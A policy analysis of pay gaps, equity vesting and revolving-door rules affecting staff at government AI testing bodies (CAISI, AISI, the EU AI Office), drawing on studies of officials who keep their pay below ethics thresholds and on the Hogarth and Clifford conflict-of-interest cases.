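The AI Office hires many of its specialists as contract agents. Those in professional jobs belong to function group IV, which has grades 13 to 18. A recruit's education and experience determine the starting grade, and the EU's staff rules fix the salary for each grade. Managers at the AI Office therefore have much less room to match a company's offer than those at AISI.

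Gross salaries understate what these jobs are worth. Contract agents pay EU tax on their salaries, at rates rising from 8% to 45%, instead of national income tax. Belgium's income tax reaches 50% at fairly ordinary professional salaries. Those who move to Brussels from another country can also qualify for a 16% expatriation allowance. A contract agent may therefore take home as much as a private employee in Brussels with a noticeably higher gross salary, although the difference depends on her family and where she lived before.

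### Salary and equity at the companies

A researcher at an AI company usually receives a salary and equity, meaning shares or rights to shares. The equity vests, or becomes hers, gradually over several years to give her a reason to stay.

Suppose Company A grants a new researcher shares worth $600,000 that vest over four years. On a common schedule, a quarter vests after her first year and the rest vests monthly over the next three. The grant is worth $150,000 a year on paper, but she gets none of it if she leaves after 11 months and only half if she leaves after two years. The share price may also rise or fall. If the company is private, she may be able to sell only when it arranges a sale or lists on a stock exchange.

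Vesting makes it expensive to leave a company for a government job. A researcher who leaves Company A for CAISI after two years loses the unvested $300,000 on top of the difference in salary. An evaluator who leaves the government for a company has no unvested shares to lose and can expect a new grant when she arrives.

Published pay averages can mislead if they cover different jobs. TechTarget's *The AI talent wars explained* cites a finding by the executive search firm Heidrick & Struggles that AI officers in the United States received an average of $380,000 in cash in 2025, often with substantial equity. These are executives in many industries, and few would be candidates for a testing job. The enormous offers a few famous researchers have received are an even poorer guide to what an evaluator could earn.

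### The gap for one mid-career researcher

A researcher with several years' experience who does not manage anyone would earn $154,439 at CAISI, the middle of Band IV in Washington, or £110,000 at AISI, the middle of Level 5. This example assumes that an AI company would pay her $300,000 plus $150,000 a year in vesting shares in the United States, or £200,000 plus £100,000 in shares in London. These company figures are round numbers chosen to show the arithmetic, not estimates of the average offer.

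| | Government salary | Assumed company salary | Ratio on salary alone | Ratio with equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Washington | $154,439 | $300,000 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| AISI, London | £110,000 | £200,000 | 1.8 | 2.7 |

The ratio of company pay to government pay rises by about 0.65 in the United States for every extra $100,000 a year the company offers, and by about 0.9 in Britain for every extra £100,000. A cautious researcher might count shares she can't sell at half their paper value, which would lower the American ratio from 2.9 to 2.4.

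Pensions narrow the British gap. AISI would contribute £17,851 a year to this researcher's pension, and counting that as pay reduces the pay ratio including equity from 2.7 to 2.3. The company would probably contribute to a pension too, so the true ratio is between the two.

AISI's allowance makes a larger difference. On base salary alone she would earn £61,620, and the company's salary would be 3.2 times as much instead of 1.8. Including equity, the company would pay 4.9 times as much as AISI without the allowance. On salary alone, the allowance more than halves the company's percentage lead, but AISI still pays less.

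There is no comparable ratio for the AI Office, because dividing one gross salary by another would ignore differences in tax. A fair comparison would use take-home pay and specify the country of the company job and the researcher's family circumstances.

### Faster hiring and one-off payments

The American government has several ways to make its offers more attractive. CAISI has used one of them, direct-hire authority, to recruit members of technical staff for its Frontier Assessment team, on the grounds that NIST has a "severe shortage" of candidates. This authority lets CAISI choose any qualified applicant without rating and ranking them all, and without applying the usual preference for military veterans.

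This speeds up hiring but does not raise pay, since recruits still enter NIST's ordinary Bands IV and V. The jobs are also not especially secure. The appointment can be extended to four years, and a recruit may have to serve a one-year trial period, after which the job ends unless the government certifies in writing that keeping the recruit would advance the public interest.

For a critical job, an agency may pay a recruitment incentive of up to a quarter of the recruit's yearly basic pay, Government Executive (2025) reported. If basic pay includes locality pay for this purpose, an evaluator at NIST's pay ceiling could get another $49,300 for a year's service, bringing her total to $246,500. The incentive does not count as basic pay, so it would not push her over the senior-employee threshold.

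In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) made it easier for agencies to get waivers of the usual rules on incentives. Agencies had rarely sought these waivers. OPM had been receiving requests since 2008, but by then it had approved only 15 waivers for recruitment incentives, at six agencies.

### Critical position pay

Critical position pay increases the salary itself. Under a 1990 law, OPM can, after consulting the White House budget office, let an agency pay more for a job that requires an extremely high level of expertise and is critical to an important mission. The agency may do so only as far as necessary to recruit or keep someone exceptionally well qualified.

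OPM relaxed its regulations on critical position pay on 26 August 2026. Previously, an agency could normally pay up to Level II of the Executive Schedule, now $228,000. It had to show "exceptional circumstances" to pay up to Level I and needed the President's written approval to go higher. OPM's *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026) makes Level I the normal maximum and lets OPM's director approve higher rates if the agency justifies them with evidence such as market data. In a memorandum, *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026), OPM's director, Kupor, gives this year's Level I rate as $253,100 and urges agencies to make full use of the authority.

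If the mid-career researcher were paid $253,100, the assumed company's salary would be only 1.2 times hers, and its whole package 1.8 times. But the law requires exceptional qualifications, so she might not be eligible. Kupor's examples of suitable jobs include "advanced research leaders" and senior cyber executives. The head of a CAISI testing team, or its best specialist in biological risks, would have a stronger case.

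Agencies have rarely used the power in the past. In 2025 OPM had authorised it for 65 positions across 15 agencies, but only nine of those agencies used it, for 25 people in total. The law allows 800 positions at any one time across the government. In May 2026 President Trump approved up to 400 for investment programmes related to national security, with pay of up to $400,000. If agencies fill all 400 and the earlier 65 authorisations continue, 335 will remain for everyone else.

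Kupor (2026), in *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals*, explains that agencies needed the higher rates to recruit investment, engineering, financial and legal professionals for work on critical minerals and other strategic supplies. He names the Department of Commerce as one of the agencies that could use these rates. The department could therefore pay someone who negotiates a mining investment twice the maximum that NIST's ordinary scale allows for an evaluator at CAISI. Kupor justifies the higher rates for investment staff by arguing that federal pay has fallen behind the private sector for certain exceptional skills. His argument applies equally to people who can test frontier models, and OPM's director can now approve such a rate for an evaluator without the President's approval.

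CAISI would still have to find the money. Raising ten evaluators' pay from NIST's ceiling to Level I would cost $559,000 a year in salaries, or 5.6% of the centre's $10 million budget. Raising their pay to $400,000 each would take a fifth of the budget. A House bill would provide $20 million a year, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

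An evaluator also could not count on keeping critical pay. The agency reviews it every year and may reduce or end it, for instance if the agency decides it no longer needs the higher rate to keep her. She cannot appeal the decision through the usual employment procedures if the agency told her beforehand that the rate was temporary. However, if she has signed an agreement to stay for a certain period and leaves early, she does not have to repay what she has received. Critical pay therefore encourages her to stay only through future salary, and a company hiring her does not need to cover any repayment to the government.

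### Whether critical pay makes an evaluator a "senior" employee

Critical pay would usually put a top evaluator over the senior-employee threshold, which is $197,220 in basic pay for 2026. An evaluator in Washington whose total pay has just reached NIST's ceiling of $197,200 is well below that threshold, because only about $147,000 of her pay is basic pay and the rest is locality pay.

Critical pay replaces both parts with a single rate, which eCFR's *Treatment as rate of basic pay* treats as basic pay for all purposes except a few listed ones, none of which concerns ethics law. The exception that OPM added in August covers how agencies set pay on the General Schedule, the standard federal scale. The regulations don't mention Section 207, but it seems clear that the critical pay rate counts as basic pay there too.

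The critical rate can't be lower than this evaluator's existing pay, including locality pay, so a raise of just $20 would put her over the threshold. At Level I she would be $55,880 above it. Someone lower on the pay scale could get a substantial raise and stay below it. For example, if CAISI raised the mid-career researcher's pay from $154,439 to $190,000, she would still be $7,220 below the threshold.

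Once over the threshold, the evaluator would face the one-year contact ban and the one-year limit on helping foreign governments, but she could still start work at Company A immediately. These restrictions are a minor drawback for someone who wants to do research there and would earn $55,900 more a year. They would matter more to an evaluator who hoped to manage the company's relations with CAISI. The government would also benefit, because the contact ban would then cover some of the people who know its tests in the most detail.

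### Other routes past the ceiling

NIST has a separate power that could raise pay further. U.S. Code's *Hiring critical technical experts* (2024) lets it hire up to 15 scientific, engineering and professional staff outside the normal pay rules, with basic pay up to the Vice President's official salary, which exceeds Level I. The 15 positions cover all of NIST, and the power expires in August 2027 unless Congress renews it. Because the law refers to basic pay, an evaluator hired this way with basic pay above the threshold would face the same one-year ban.

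Agencies could also use senior scientific posts, for which OPM lists a maximum of $228,000, or $30,800 more than NIST's usual ceiling. That is enough to reward a few outstanding people who don't want to become managers, but the pay would still be far below a company's offer once equity is included.

None of these routes replaces the shares a recruit gives up when she leaves a company. Tech Force, a federal programme for hiring technologists, tries to solve this by letting people take leave from their employers, work full time for the government and keep their deferred compensation. By June 2026 it had hired roughly 200 technologists for more than 20 agencies. Kupor mentioned only one who had come directly from a partner company, so that part of the scheme was still largely untested.

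The arrangement would be awkward for evaluators. A researcher on leave from Company A who still held its shares generally could not test its models without a waiver, and might also have to avoid some tests of its rivals. Because there are so few frontier companies, CAISI could be paying a specialist who had to stay out of much of its most important work. A recruit who sold her shares or gave up the unvested ones would be more useful to CAISI, but she would bear the cost that Tech Force is designed to remove.

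### What governments can offer besides money

AISI tells applicants that they will have early access to several companies' models, plenty of computing power, and the freedom to do research without pressure to ship a product. It also offers chances to publish, money for conferences, and five days a year for learning. Companies can't easily match the breadth of access, because someone who works for one developer can rarely examine its rivals' unreleased models.

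AISI can also recruit more widely than CAISI. It hires technical staff of almost all nationalities and sponsors their visas, whereas NIST required US citizenship for the CAISI research scientist post. This is an advantage in a field with many international researchers, but it only helps when AISI is hiring, and its careers page listed no open technical roles in late November 2026.

CAISI also promises important work in its job notices, but events in 2026 have made that promise less convincing. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, and that the centre's tests seemed to have little influence on the government's decision to restrict two Anthropic models. Researchers who would accept lower pay to publish or to influence government decisions now have less reason to do so.

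Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told Congress in July that people with the skills to test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants CAISI to recruit them for "tours of duty", or limited periods of public service, which would at least cap the pay they give up. With the company package assumed above, the mid-career researcher would forgo about $591,000 before tax over a two-year tour on her ordinary salary, or about $394,000 if CAISI paid her at Level I.

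## Do restrictions and pay gaps change who joins, who leaves and who complies?

An unpaid three-month waiting period costs an evaluator a quarter of a year's pay at the company she is joining. If she earns AISI's top salary of £145,000 and Company A offers her an illustrative £400,000, the wait costs her £100,000 before tax, or about eight months of her government salary. If the offer were £180,000, the wait would cost her £45,000, or less than four months of her government salary.

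She recovers the larger loss sooner. At £400,000 she earns £255,000 a year more than she did at AISI, so she makes up the £100,000 in under five months. At £180,000 she earns only £35,000 a year more, so she needs more than 15 months to make up the £45,000. A wide pay gap therefore makes a wait a weaker reason to stay in government, even though the wait costs her more. Company A could also cover the cost with a signing payment. If it doesn't, she has to live for three months without a salary, which is hard for someone with rent and few savings.

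The cost of a contact ban depends on how much of the new job involves talking to the government. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* estimates this cost for congressional staff who became lobbyists. Immediately after leaving, those who had earned enough to fall under a one-year contact ban brought in about $98,481 of lobbying revenue, compared with $215,038 for those who had avoided the ban by moving below the pay threshold in their last year. The difference of $116,557 shrank sharply once the ban expired. These figures are client payments, not salaries, and the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the timing suggests that the ban itself substantially reduced the covered lobbyists' revenue.

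Clients pay well for recent officials. Shaw (2026) reported that a new gas company was paying $380,000 a quarter for a lobbyist who had run oil and gas leasing policy at the Interior Department until that spring. The report does not show that the lobbyist broke a rule. A client would presumably pay much less for someone who had to avoid the department for a year.

A contact ban would remove much of the value to an AI company of hiring an official to manage its relations with CAISI, but almost none of the value of hiring an evaluator to build models, because the company would still benefit from her expertise. In *Exposing the Revolving Door*, Emery and Faccio found that firms were more likely to win federal contracts after appointing a regulator who had left office within the previous two years, and they attribute this to knowledge.

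Someone who expects a restriction to cost her money can decline the government job, arrange her post so that the rule doesn't apply, or break the rule. Researchers know most about the second response because it shows up in payroll records.

### Federal employees who hold down their pay

Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, looked for federal employees who keep their basic pay below the senior-employee threshold to avoid the one-year contact ban in Section 207. They used payroll records for the civilian workforce from 2004 to 2021. The 22 million "employees" they report are yearly records, so a person who worked for ten of those years counts ten times. About 2.2% of the records show basic pay above the threshold.

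If nobody cared about the ban, the number of employees at each salary should change smoothly across the threshold. For each agency, the researchers counted staff in $1,000 salary bands and fitted a smooth curve to the counts away from the threshold, allowing for the usual crowding at the top of pay grades. They then compared this curve with the actual counts near the threshold. An unusual cluster just below the threshold, with a matching gap just above, suggests that some people deliberately kept their salaries under it.

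They found such clusters in 33 of 166 agencies, including the SEC and the Department of Commerce. When they repeated the test at a false threshold $20,000 lower, only two agencies showed a cluster. In the 33 agencies, they estimate that 49% of staff respond to the ban and forgo about $6,400 a year, or 7.4% of the average salary.

The 49% is the share of expected employees who were missing just above the threshold. It doesn't show that half of everyone at these agencies wants a private job. Only 4.3% of the agencies' employees were ever within $5,000 below the threshold. The $6,400 is the amount given up by someone who only just finds it worthwhile to stay below the threshold, so others who stayed below gave up less.

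The estimates for single agencies are also very imprecise. The estimated share at the Department of Commerce is 100%, with a standard error of about 50 percentage points. The list of 33 agencies has no separate entry for NIST, which is part of Commerce. When the researchers fitted a slightly more flexible curve, the average share across agencies fell to 28%.

Still, employees in these clusters across the government had received nearly 30% more promotions than colleagues in a similar pay range who never entered one, so they don't look like weak performers who couldn't get promoted. Their progress slowed as they approached the threshold. They were also more likely to leave government, and those who left were about twice as likely as other leavers to become lobbyists, although fewer than one in 200 did.

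The SEC provides the best evidence that the ban caused the clustering. In 2003 it was moving to a new pay system with large raises that could have brought many employees under the ban, so the Office of Government Ethics exempted their posts. The exemptions ended in April 2014 at the SEC's request. Salaries clustered below the threshold from 2014 on, but not before.

### Why a large pay gap may not lead to avoidance

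The researchers' model shows when holding down one's pay is worthwhile. In its simplest form, the largest share of salary that an employee would give up is:

(λ × θ × τ) ÷ (r − μ)

Here λ is the yearly rate at which private job offers arrive, which the researchers set at the agency's exit rate. θ is the attractiveness of private work relative to government work, including pay and personal preference. τ is the share of future private earnings that the ban destroys, r is the rate at which people discount future income, and μ is the growth rate of pay. For the SEC, the calculation is:

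(0.118 × 2.8 × 0.029) ÷ (0.10 − 0.018) = 11.7%

That is about $22,000 on a salary of $185,000, which matches the sacrifice estimated from the SEC's payroll. The researchers worked out θ from that estimate, so the match is not an independent test.

An AI company's pay could make θ very large for an evaluator. The researchers chose τ as if the ban cost a former official a full year of private earnings, but they acknowledge that former officials could still work during that year. An evaluator who became a laboratory researcher could do nearly all of her new job under the ban, so her τ would be close to zero. The model's result would then also be close to zero, however much the company paid. The model predicts avoidance mainly among people who want jobs in lobbying or policy.

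Among CAISI's evaluators, mainly those offered critical position pay would face this choice. One at NIST's pay ceiling would have to refuse a raise of almost $56,000 a year to stay below the threshold. In Kalmenovitz and colleagues' main estimates, the largest sacrifice at any agency was $32,000, at the Farm Credit Administration, so few evaluators are likely to refuse the raise.

### Leniency and the simulated rules

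After the SEC's exemption ended, the ban applied only to attorneys paid above the threshold. Kalmenovitz and colleagues compared about 600 attorneys within $5,000 of it. Attorneys above the threshold became 35 percentage points more likely to bring an enforcement action in a given year, relative to those below, an increase about as large as the sample average. This suggests that the prospect of private work had made them lenient.

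However, the attorneys could partly choose which side of the threshold they were on. The proportion just below it rose from 64% before the change to 94% afterwards. The few who remained above it may have cared a lot about enforcement and had no plans to leave. In that case, the ban would have separated two kinds of attorney without making anyone stricter.

The researchers also found that agencies with clustering had 15% fewer regulations than other agencies, and that companies spent fewer hours complying with those regulations. This is weaker evidence of leniency, because the comparison doesn't adjust for differences in the agencies' work.

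Kalmenovitz and colleagues then used their model to simulate three changes to the rules:

| Change | Leniency | Supply of people to government |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year ban instead of one year | Down 0.5% | Down 0.13% |
| No ban based on seniority | Up 1.7% | Up 0.18% |
| Leniency twice as costly to officials, through better monitoring | Down 50% | Down 4.1% |

In the model, a longer ban has little effect because employees can avoid it by staying below the salary threshold. Those who give up salary to do so also have more reason to please a future employer. For the SEC and the Department of Commerce, the model predicts slightly more leniency under a two-year ban. Better monitoring has a much larger effect because employees can't avoid it by refusing a raise. It also makes government work less attractive, since being lenient no longer helps officials' private job prospects as much.

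The estimates of how many people would take a government career depend heavily on the researchers' assumption that a 1% fall in its lifetime value reduces the number willing to take one by 0.25%. Candidates for a small employer such as AISI probably respond more strongly, because they can do similar work elsewhere. If the response were eight times as strong, a two-year ban would reduce the number of willing candidates by about 1%.

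The estimates changed considerably between drafts, more in size than in direction. The Gupta Governance Institute's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), which summarises a version presented that April, reported clustering in 13 agencies, where 32% of staff gave up pay and the marginal employee gave up $4,000. These agencies had 51% fewer regulations than others, and doubling the restriction would reduce leniency by 2%. By October the figures were 33 agencies, 49% of staff and $6,400, but only 15% fewer regulations and a 0.5% fall in leniency. Xiao (2025) lists the paper as forthcoming in the *Journal of Finance*, so the final figures may differ again.

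### Other ways to avoid a rule

Wirsching found the same behaviour in Congress, where employees have more control over their pay. The ban there covers staff who earn at least 75% of a member's salary, which has been $130,500 for most staff since 2009. She studied 59,471 full-time staff from 2001 to 2016. After Congress strengthened the rules in 2007, about 18% more staff earned just below the threshold than just above it, a difference that did not exist before.

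One senior staffer described a colleague who had turned down a raise, explaining, "I don't want to get this extra lobbying ban." Others let their pay fall. Staff whose pay dropped from above the ban's pay threshold to below it were two to three percentage points more likely to leave for lobbying that year, compared with an average of 1.5%. More than nine in ten of these pay drops involved no demotion, so staff could often escape the ban without losing rank.

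The ban and its threshold had existed since 1989 but were little enforced before 2007. The new law made staff disclose job negotiations and required Congress to publish notices of who was covered. Staff apparently began to avoid the ban once they expected it to be enforced. A lack of avoidance is therefore not always a good sign, because people don't need to rearrange their careers around a rule they can safely ignore.

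Avoidance can also make a restriction look more effective than it is. Cain and Drutman (2014) compared staff covered by the ban with colleagues who earned slightly less, and found that the covered group became less likely to move into lobbying within a year. Wirsching points out that this comparison assumes people don't move between the groups. If would-be lobbyists cut their pay to escape coverage, the covered group will produce fewer lobbyists even if the total stays the same. She accepts that the law may still have somewhat reduced moves into lobbying, since only a small fraction of staff appear to have avoided it.

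Some congressional staff left in 2007 while Congress was still debating the new rules. Wirsching cites researchers who argue that former staff avoid registering as lobbyists or move into less regulated work.

An evaluator in Britain has less to gain from managing her salary, because AISI's technical allowance does not change her grade and the Business Appointment Rules cover every grade. If she is below the Senior Civil Service, she could instead wait out the rules by spending a year at a university before joining Company A, because she normally needs no approval for a job she takes more than a year after leaving. In the EU she would need to wait two years. A large pay gap makes this expensive. If Company A paid £400,000 a year and the university paid £60,000, she would forgo £340,000 in one year to avoid an imposed wait that might have cost her £100,000 or might never have been imposed.

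### People who never apply

The best evidence on whether restrictions deter people from joining comes from elected politicians. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) compared American states that restricted lobbying by former legislators with states that had not yet done so or never did. After a state passed such a law, about 15% fewer new candidates entered its legislative races. Sitting legislators became 3.7 percentage points more likely to seek re-election, from a baseline of 78%. The laws appear to have discouraged people from joining and encouraged those already in office to stay.

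In their model, a restriction mainly deters capable people who could earn well elsewhere, and has little effect on those with strong political convictions. The number of moderate and independent candidates fell most, which supports the prediction about convictions, but the results on education, their measure of ability, were mixed. Gamalerio and Trombetta found that restrictions in Italy raised politicians' level of education, though those rules concerned local executives and jobs in public bodies. A restriction on evaluators might similarly favour applicants who care most about AI safety, but these studies can't show whether those applicants would be better or worse at testing models.

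Law and Long (2012) studied the commissioners who regulate American electricity companies, a job closer to that of evaluators. According to Kalmenovitz and colleagues, commissioners under post-employment restrictions served shorter terms and struggled to find private jobs, while industrial electricity prices fell temporarily and other prices didn't change. Kalmenovitz and colleagues see the trouble finding jobs as a sign that the restrictions attracted weaker commissioners, but it could equally mean that the restrictions worked as intended and kept capable people out of the industry for a while. The shorter terms conflict with the finding that legislators stayed longer.

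Strickland's 2020 study of state legislators is hard to use because later researchers give conflicting accounts of its result. Fisman and colleagues write that interest groups hired fewer former legislators where waiting periods were longer, but Kalmenovitz and colleagues write that longer periods did not significantly reduce such moves. In Fisman and colleagues' own data, the share of former legislators who registered as lobbyists within a year of leaving fell by 3.9 percentage points, from 6.1%.

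These laws restrict lobbying, the work that makes many former legislators most valuable. The closest equivalent for an evaluator is a waiting period before she can join a laboratory. A contact ban should deter far fewer technical applicants than a waiting period would. None of the studies measures how many machine-learning researchers would refuse a government job because of either rule.

### What higher pay can do

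In a recruitment drive for public jobs in Mexico, Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) randomly assigned the salary advertised at each site. Higher pay attracted applicants who were more able and no less interested in public service, and it made people more likely to accept an offer. The researchers estimated that a 1% rise in pay increased the supply of recruits by about 2%, eight times the response that Kalmenovitz and colleagues assumed for the federal government.

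The experiment supports the idea behind AISI's technical allowance and weakens the objection that higher pay attracts people who care only about money. But the higher salary was only about a third above the lower one. In the earlier example of an AISI researcher, the allowance already raises her pay by 79%, from £61,620 to £110,000, and the assumed company package is still 2.7 times as large. The experiment can't show how much another £20,000 would matter to someone in her position.

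The pay gaps in research on federal regulators are also smaller than the gap between government and AI companies. In the study by Kalmenovitz and colleagues, industries that lobbied the agencies with clustering paid an average of $92,252, about 10% more than industries that lobbied the other agencies. If people respond to gaps of that size, they probably respond to AI salaries too, but the estimates can't simply be extended to salaries two or three times as high as government pay. With a gap that large, some candidates may stop comparing salaries and choose government for the access or the mission.

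Higher pay does not always keep good people. Chen, Hajda and Kalmenovitz found that performance pay made regulators work harder but also led them, especially the productive ones, to quit for the private sector, according to Kalmenovitz's summary in ProMarket. One possible reason is that a record of bonuses helps companies identify the best staff. A fixed supplement such as AISI's allowance may not have this effect. It is harder to isolate how the SEC's raises in the early 2000s affected retention, because the exemption from the contact ban also made it easier for staff to leave.

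### Breaking the rule

Researchers know least about people who break the rules, because payroll records don't show phone calls and lobbying registers omit people who fail to register. The clustering studies show that some officials will give up money to stay within the law, which suggests that those officials take the ban seriously, but the studies don't show how many others ignore it.

An evaluator who ignored her waiting period and started at Company A three months early would gain £100,000 at the higher salary, the same sum that waiting those months would cost her. The British government couldn't fine her. A larger pay gap makes starting early more tempting, but she could hardly do it secretly, because the company would know her conditions and would have to put her on its payroll.

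A contact ban is easier to break unnoticed. A laboratory researcher has little reason to try, since calling her old colleagues adds nothing to her salary, but a policy hire may have a great deal to gain. Under Section 207, the civil penalty can reach the greater of $50,000 or the amount she was paid for the prohibited contact. If she was paid $116,557, the difference in first-year revenue that Wirsching found, a penalty of the same size would only cancel her gain. That penalty alone would deter her only if she were almost certain to be caught, and prosecutors bring about one Section 207 case a year across the executive branch. Most of the deterrence must therefore come from the risk of prison and a ruined reputation.

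## Who has moved between AI companies and government AI bodies, and on what terms?

Some government staff have left for AI companies, which pay more than government testing bodies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of what became CAISI, left government in 2025 and later joined Anthropic. Section 207 did not require her to wait. Daisy McGregor and James Lowe also went to Anthropic, from the British science department, and Imran Shafi left the same department for Nscale. The moves reported in 2026 are more varied.

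| Person | Kind of post | What happened | Reason given in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collin Burns | Manager | The Commerce Department chose him to run CAISI, then replaced him within days | The department wanted a different direction |
| Chris Fall | Manager | Resigned as CAISI's director after three months | None |
| Adam Beaumont | Manager | Left as AISI's interim director for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency | Return to an earlier post |
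| Geoffrey Irving | Manager and researcher | Announced that he would leave AISI to start a nonprofit | Family |
| Sriram Krishnan | Policy adviser | Left the White House to start an outside institution | To influence technology policy |
| Matt Clifford | Policy adviser and agency chair | Joined Anthropic, then resigned from the agency | To avoid distracting from the agency's work |

None of them was an ordinary evaluator, though Irving came closest because he advised most of AISI's research teams. Evaluators' moves rarely become public, so the known cases are better evidence of how governments treat conflicts of interest among senior staff than of how often evaluators leave.

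### Collin Burns and Chris Fall at CAISI

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI. Within days it instead chose Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during President Trump's first term.

Accounts differ on whether Burns ever held the job. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he was still being onboarded when the department selected Fall. NDTV reported that he left less than a week after taking office, and the Associated Press reported that the government hired and then fired him. If he took office with basic pay above the senior-employee threshold, the one-year contact ban would apply to him even after a few days' service. If he never took office, Section 207 would not cover him.

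The department thanked Burns and praised Fall's scientific leadership but did not explain the change. NDTV noted reports that the administration had forced Burns out because he had worked at Anthropic. The company had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, had declared it a supply chain risk. This dispute makes the reports plausible, but no official has confirmed them.

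The department also had an ordinary reason to hesitate. If he still held Anthropic shares, Section 208 would have barred him from tests of the company's models unless he got a waiver. But the department could have seen this problem before it chose him, so it does not explain a reversal within days.

The episode may put off other recruits, whatever the reason for it. The researcher in the earlier example gave up $300,000 in unvested shares when she left Company A after two years. If CAISI then dropped her after a week, she would have earned about $3,000 at her assumed salary there. She could ask for her old job back, but the company would not have to restore the shares.

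Fall had no such link to a company in dispute with the government, but he still left after three months, and the administration gave no reason. Earlier that month the White House had launched Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. It named the Commerce Department as a participant but not CAISI, although assessing cybersecurity risks is one of the centre's main tasks. Nothing public shows that Fall resigned over this omission, though it would be a plausible reason. Arvind Raman, the Commerce official who oversees the centre, took over on an interim basis.

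### What Ian Hogarth had to give up

People who come from industry often own shares when they join government. The most detailed public example of how a government handles this is the case of Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who in June 2023 became chair of the taskforce that preceded AISI. His last listed term as AISI's chair ran to December 2025. The code of conduct for board members of British public bodies required him to declare any financial or other interest, his own or a close family member's, that might conflict or appear to conflict with his duties.

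*Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists four investments that fell directly within the taskforce's work: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold his shares in the first three, and also his stake in the AI company Faculty, which the department had not considered in scope. He kept his Stability AI shares but arranged to make no personal gain from them. The department does not say why he kept them, but shares in private companies can be hard to sell.

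Hogarth could not profit from anything that happened to these companies after he took the post, because the sale price was the value of the shares on the day he became chair. If a stake had been worth £100,000 that day and £400,000 by the time of the sale, he would have received only £100,000. An ordinary sale would have left him with an interest in the companies' success until he sold, and perhaps a reason to delay. The fixed price removed that interest, but it means that someone joining government gives up more money the better the company does. An investor with many holdings can accept this more easily than a researcher whose savings are mostly in one company's shares.

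Hogarth also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to share non-public information with his outside interests. He remained a partner at the investment firm Plural throughout, but stepped back from its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within AISI's scope, with an exception for interests he held as a minor, passive investor in a collective fund. Keeping the two roles separate therefore depended partly on Hogarth not telling his partners at Plural what he learned at AISI, which outsiders could not check.

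His case only partly shows what an evaluator would have to do. The chair of a public body can have other jobs, so the department had to manage interests that continued through his term. An evaluator usually leaves her old employer before starting, and her remaining ties are mainly shares, friends and perhaps the hope of going back.

### Matt Clifford's two jobs

The same code of conduct led to a very different arrangement for Matt Clifford, who briefly worked for an AI company while chairing a public agency. Clifford had helped set up the 2023 AI safety summit and the taskforce that became AISI, and had written the government's plan for AI. He stepped down as the prime minister's AI adviser in 2025, according to The Stack, but continued to chair the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science with public money.

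On 31 July 2026 officials learned that Clifford intended to join Anthropic. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which sponsors ARIA, assessed the conflict and concluded that he could do both jobs. In August the department's interim permanent secretary agreed the conditions. Clifford would step back from decisions that could be seen to benefit Anthropic, and safeguards would keep information he obtained at ARIA from helping the company.

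On 2 September it became public that Clifford would be Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, leading its work with governments outside North America. ARIA has a commercial licence with Anthropic, as it does with other AI providers, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, which drew on reporting by the news site Sifted. ARIA's chair was therefore working for one of its suppliers. Anthropic said that he neither took part in nor saw ARIA's commercial discussions with the company, which ARIA's executives handled with the help of outside lawyers. Nobody has alleged that he did anything improper.

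Two days later Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister. In the letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest", because much of the research ARIA funds involves AI. She asked how the government had protected confidence in ARIA's independence, what assessment it had made, and how it would prevent commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. Finally, she asked whether any conflict would be too significant to manage through recusal.

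Clifford decided to resign on 6 September and announced it the next day, five days after his new job became public. He wrote that he did not want it to become "a distraction from Aria's incredible work" (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026). The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, which is consistent with his explanation because the pressure was itself a distraction.

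Liam Byrne chairs the Business and Trade Committee, which oversees the business department. In the committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), he put six more questions to the department's Secretary of State. He asked when Clifford had told the government, what criteria officials had used, and whether they had considered how the arrangement would look to Parliament and the public. He also asked the government to publish the assessment and say whether it would review its rules on moves between senior policy posts and large technology companies.

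The science minister, McDonald (2026), replied to Onwurah on 18 September. He had agreed that Clifford would stay on until 6 November while the department began to look for a successor, so the conflict continued for two more months. The department tightened the conditions for that period:

- ARIA could agree no partnerships with Anthropic, and Clifford had to stay out of any discussion of possible ones.
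- He had to step back from decisions that could influence the wider AI sector in ways that disproportionately helped Anthropic.
- He could not use the chair to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile.
- If Anthropic took a public position that might conflict with his duties at ARIA, he had to raise it.
- ARIA had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using these measures.

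McDonald said he was confident in the arrangements but asked officials to look at ways to strengthen how the new department handles conflicts of interest. He described the assessment without publishing it. He did not answer Onwurah's question about when recusal would not be enough, which matters most for future cases. If much of the agency's work involves AI, a chair who must recuse himself from any decision that might affect the AI sector can do only part of the job, while a narrower recusal would leave decisions open to doubt.

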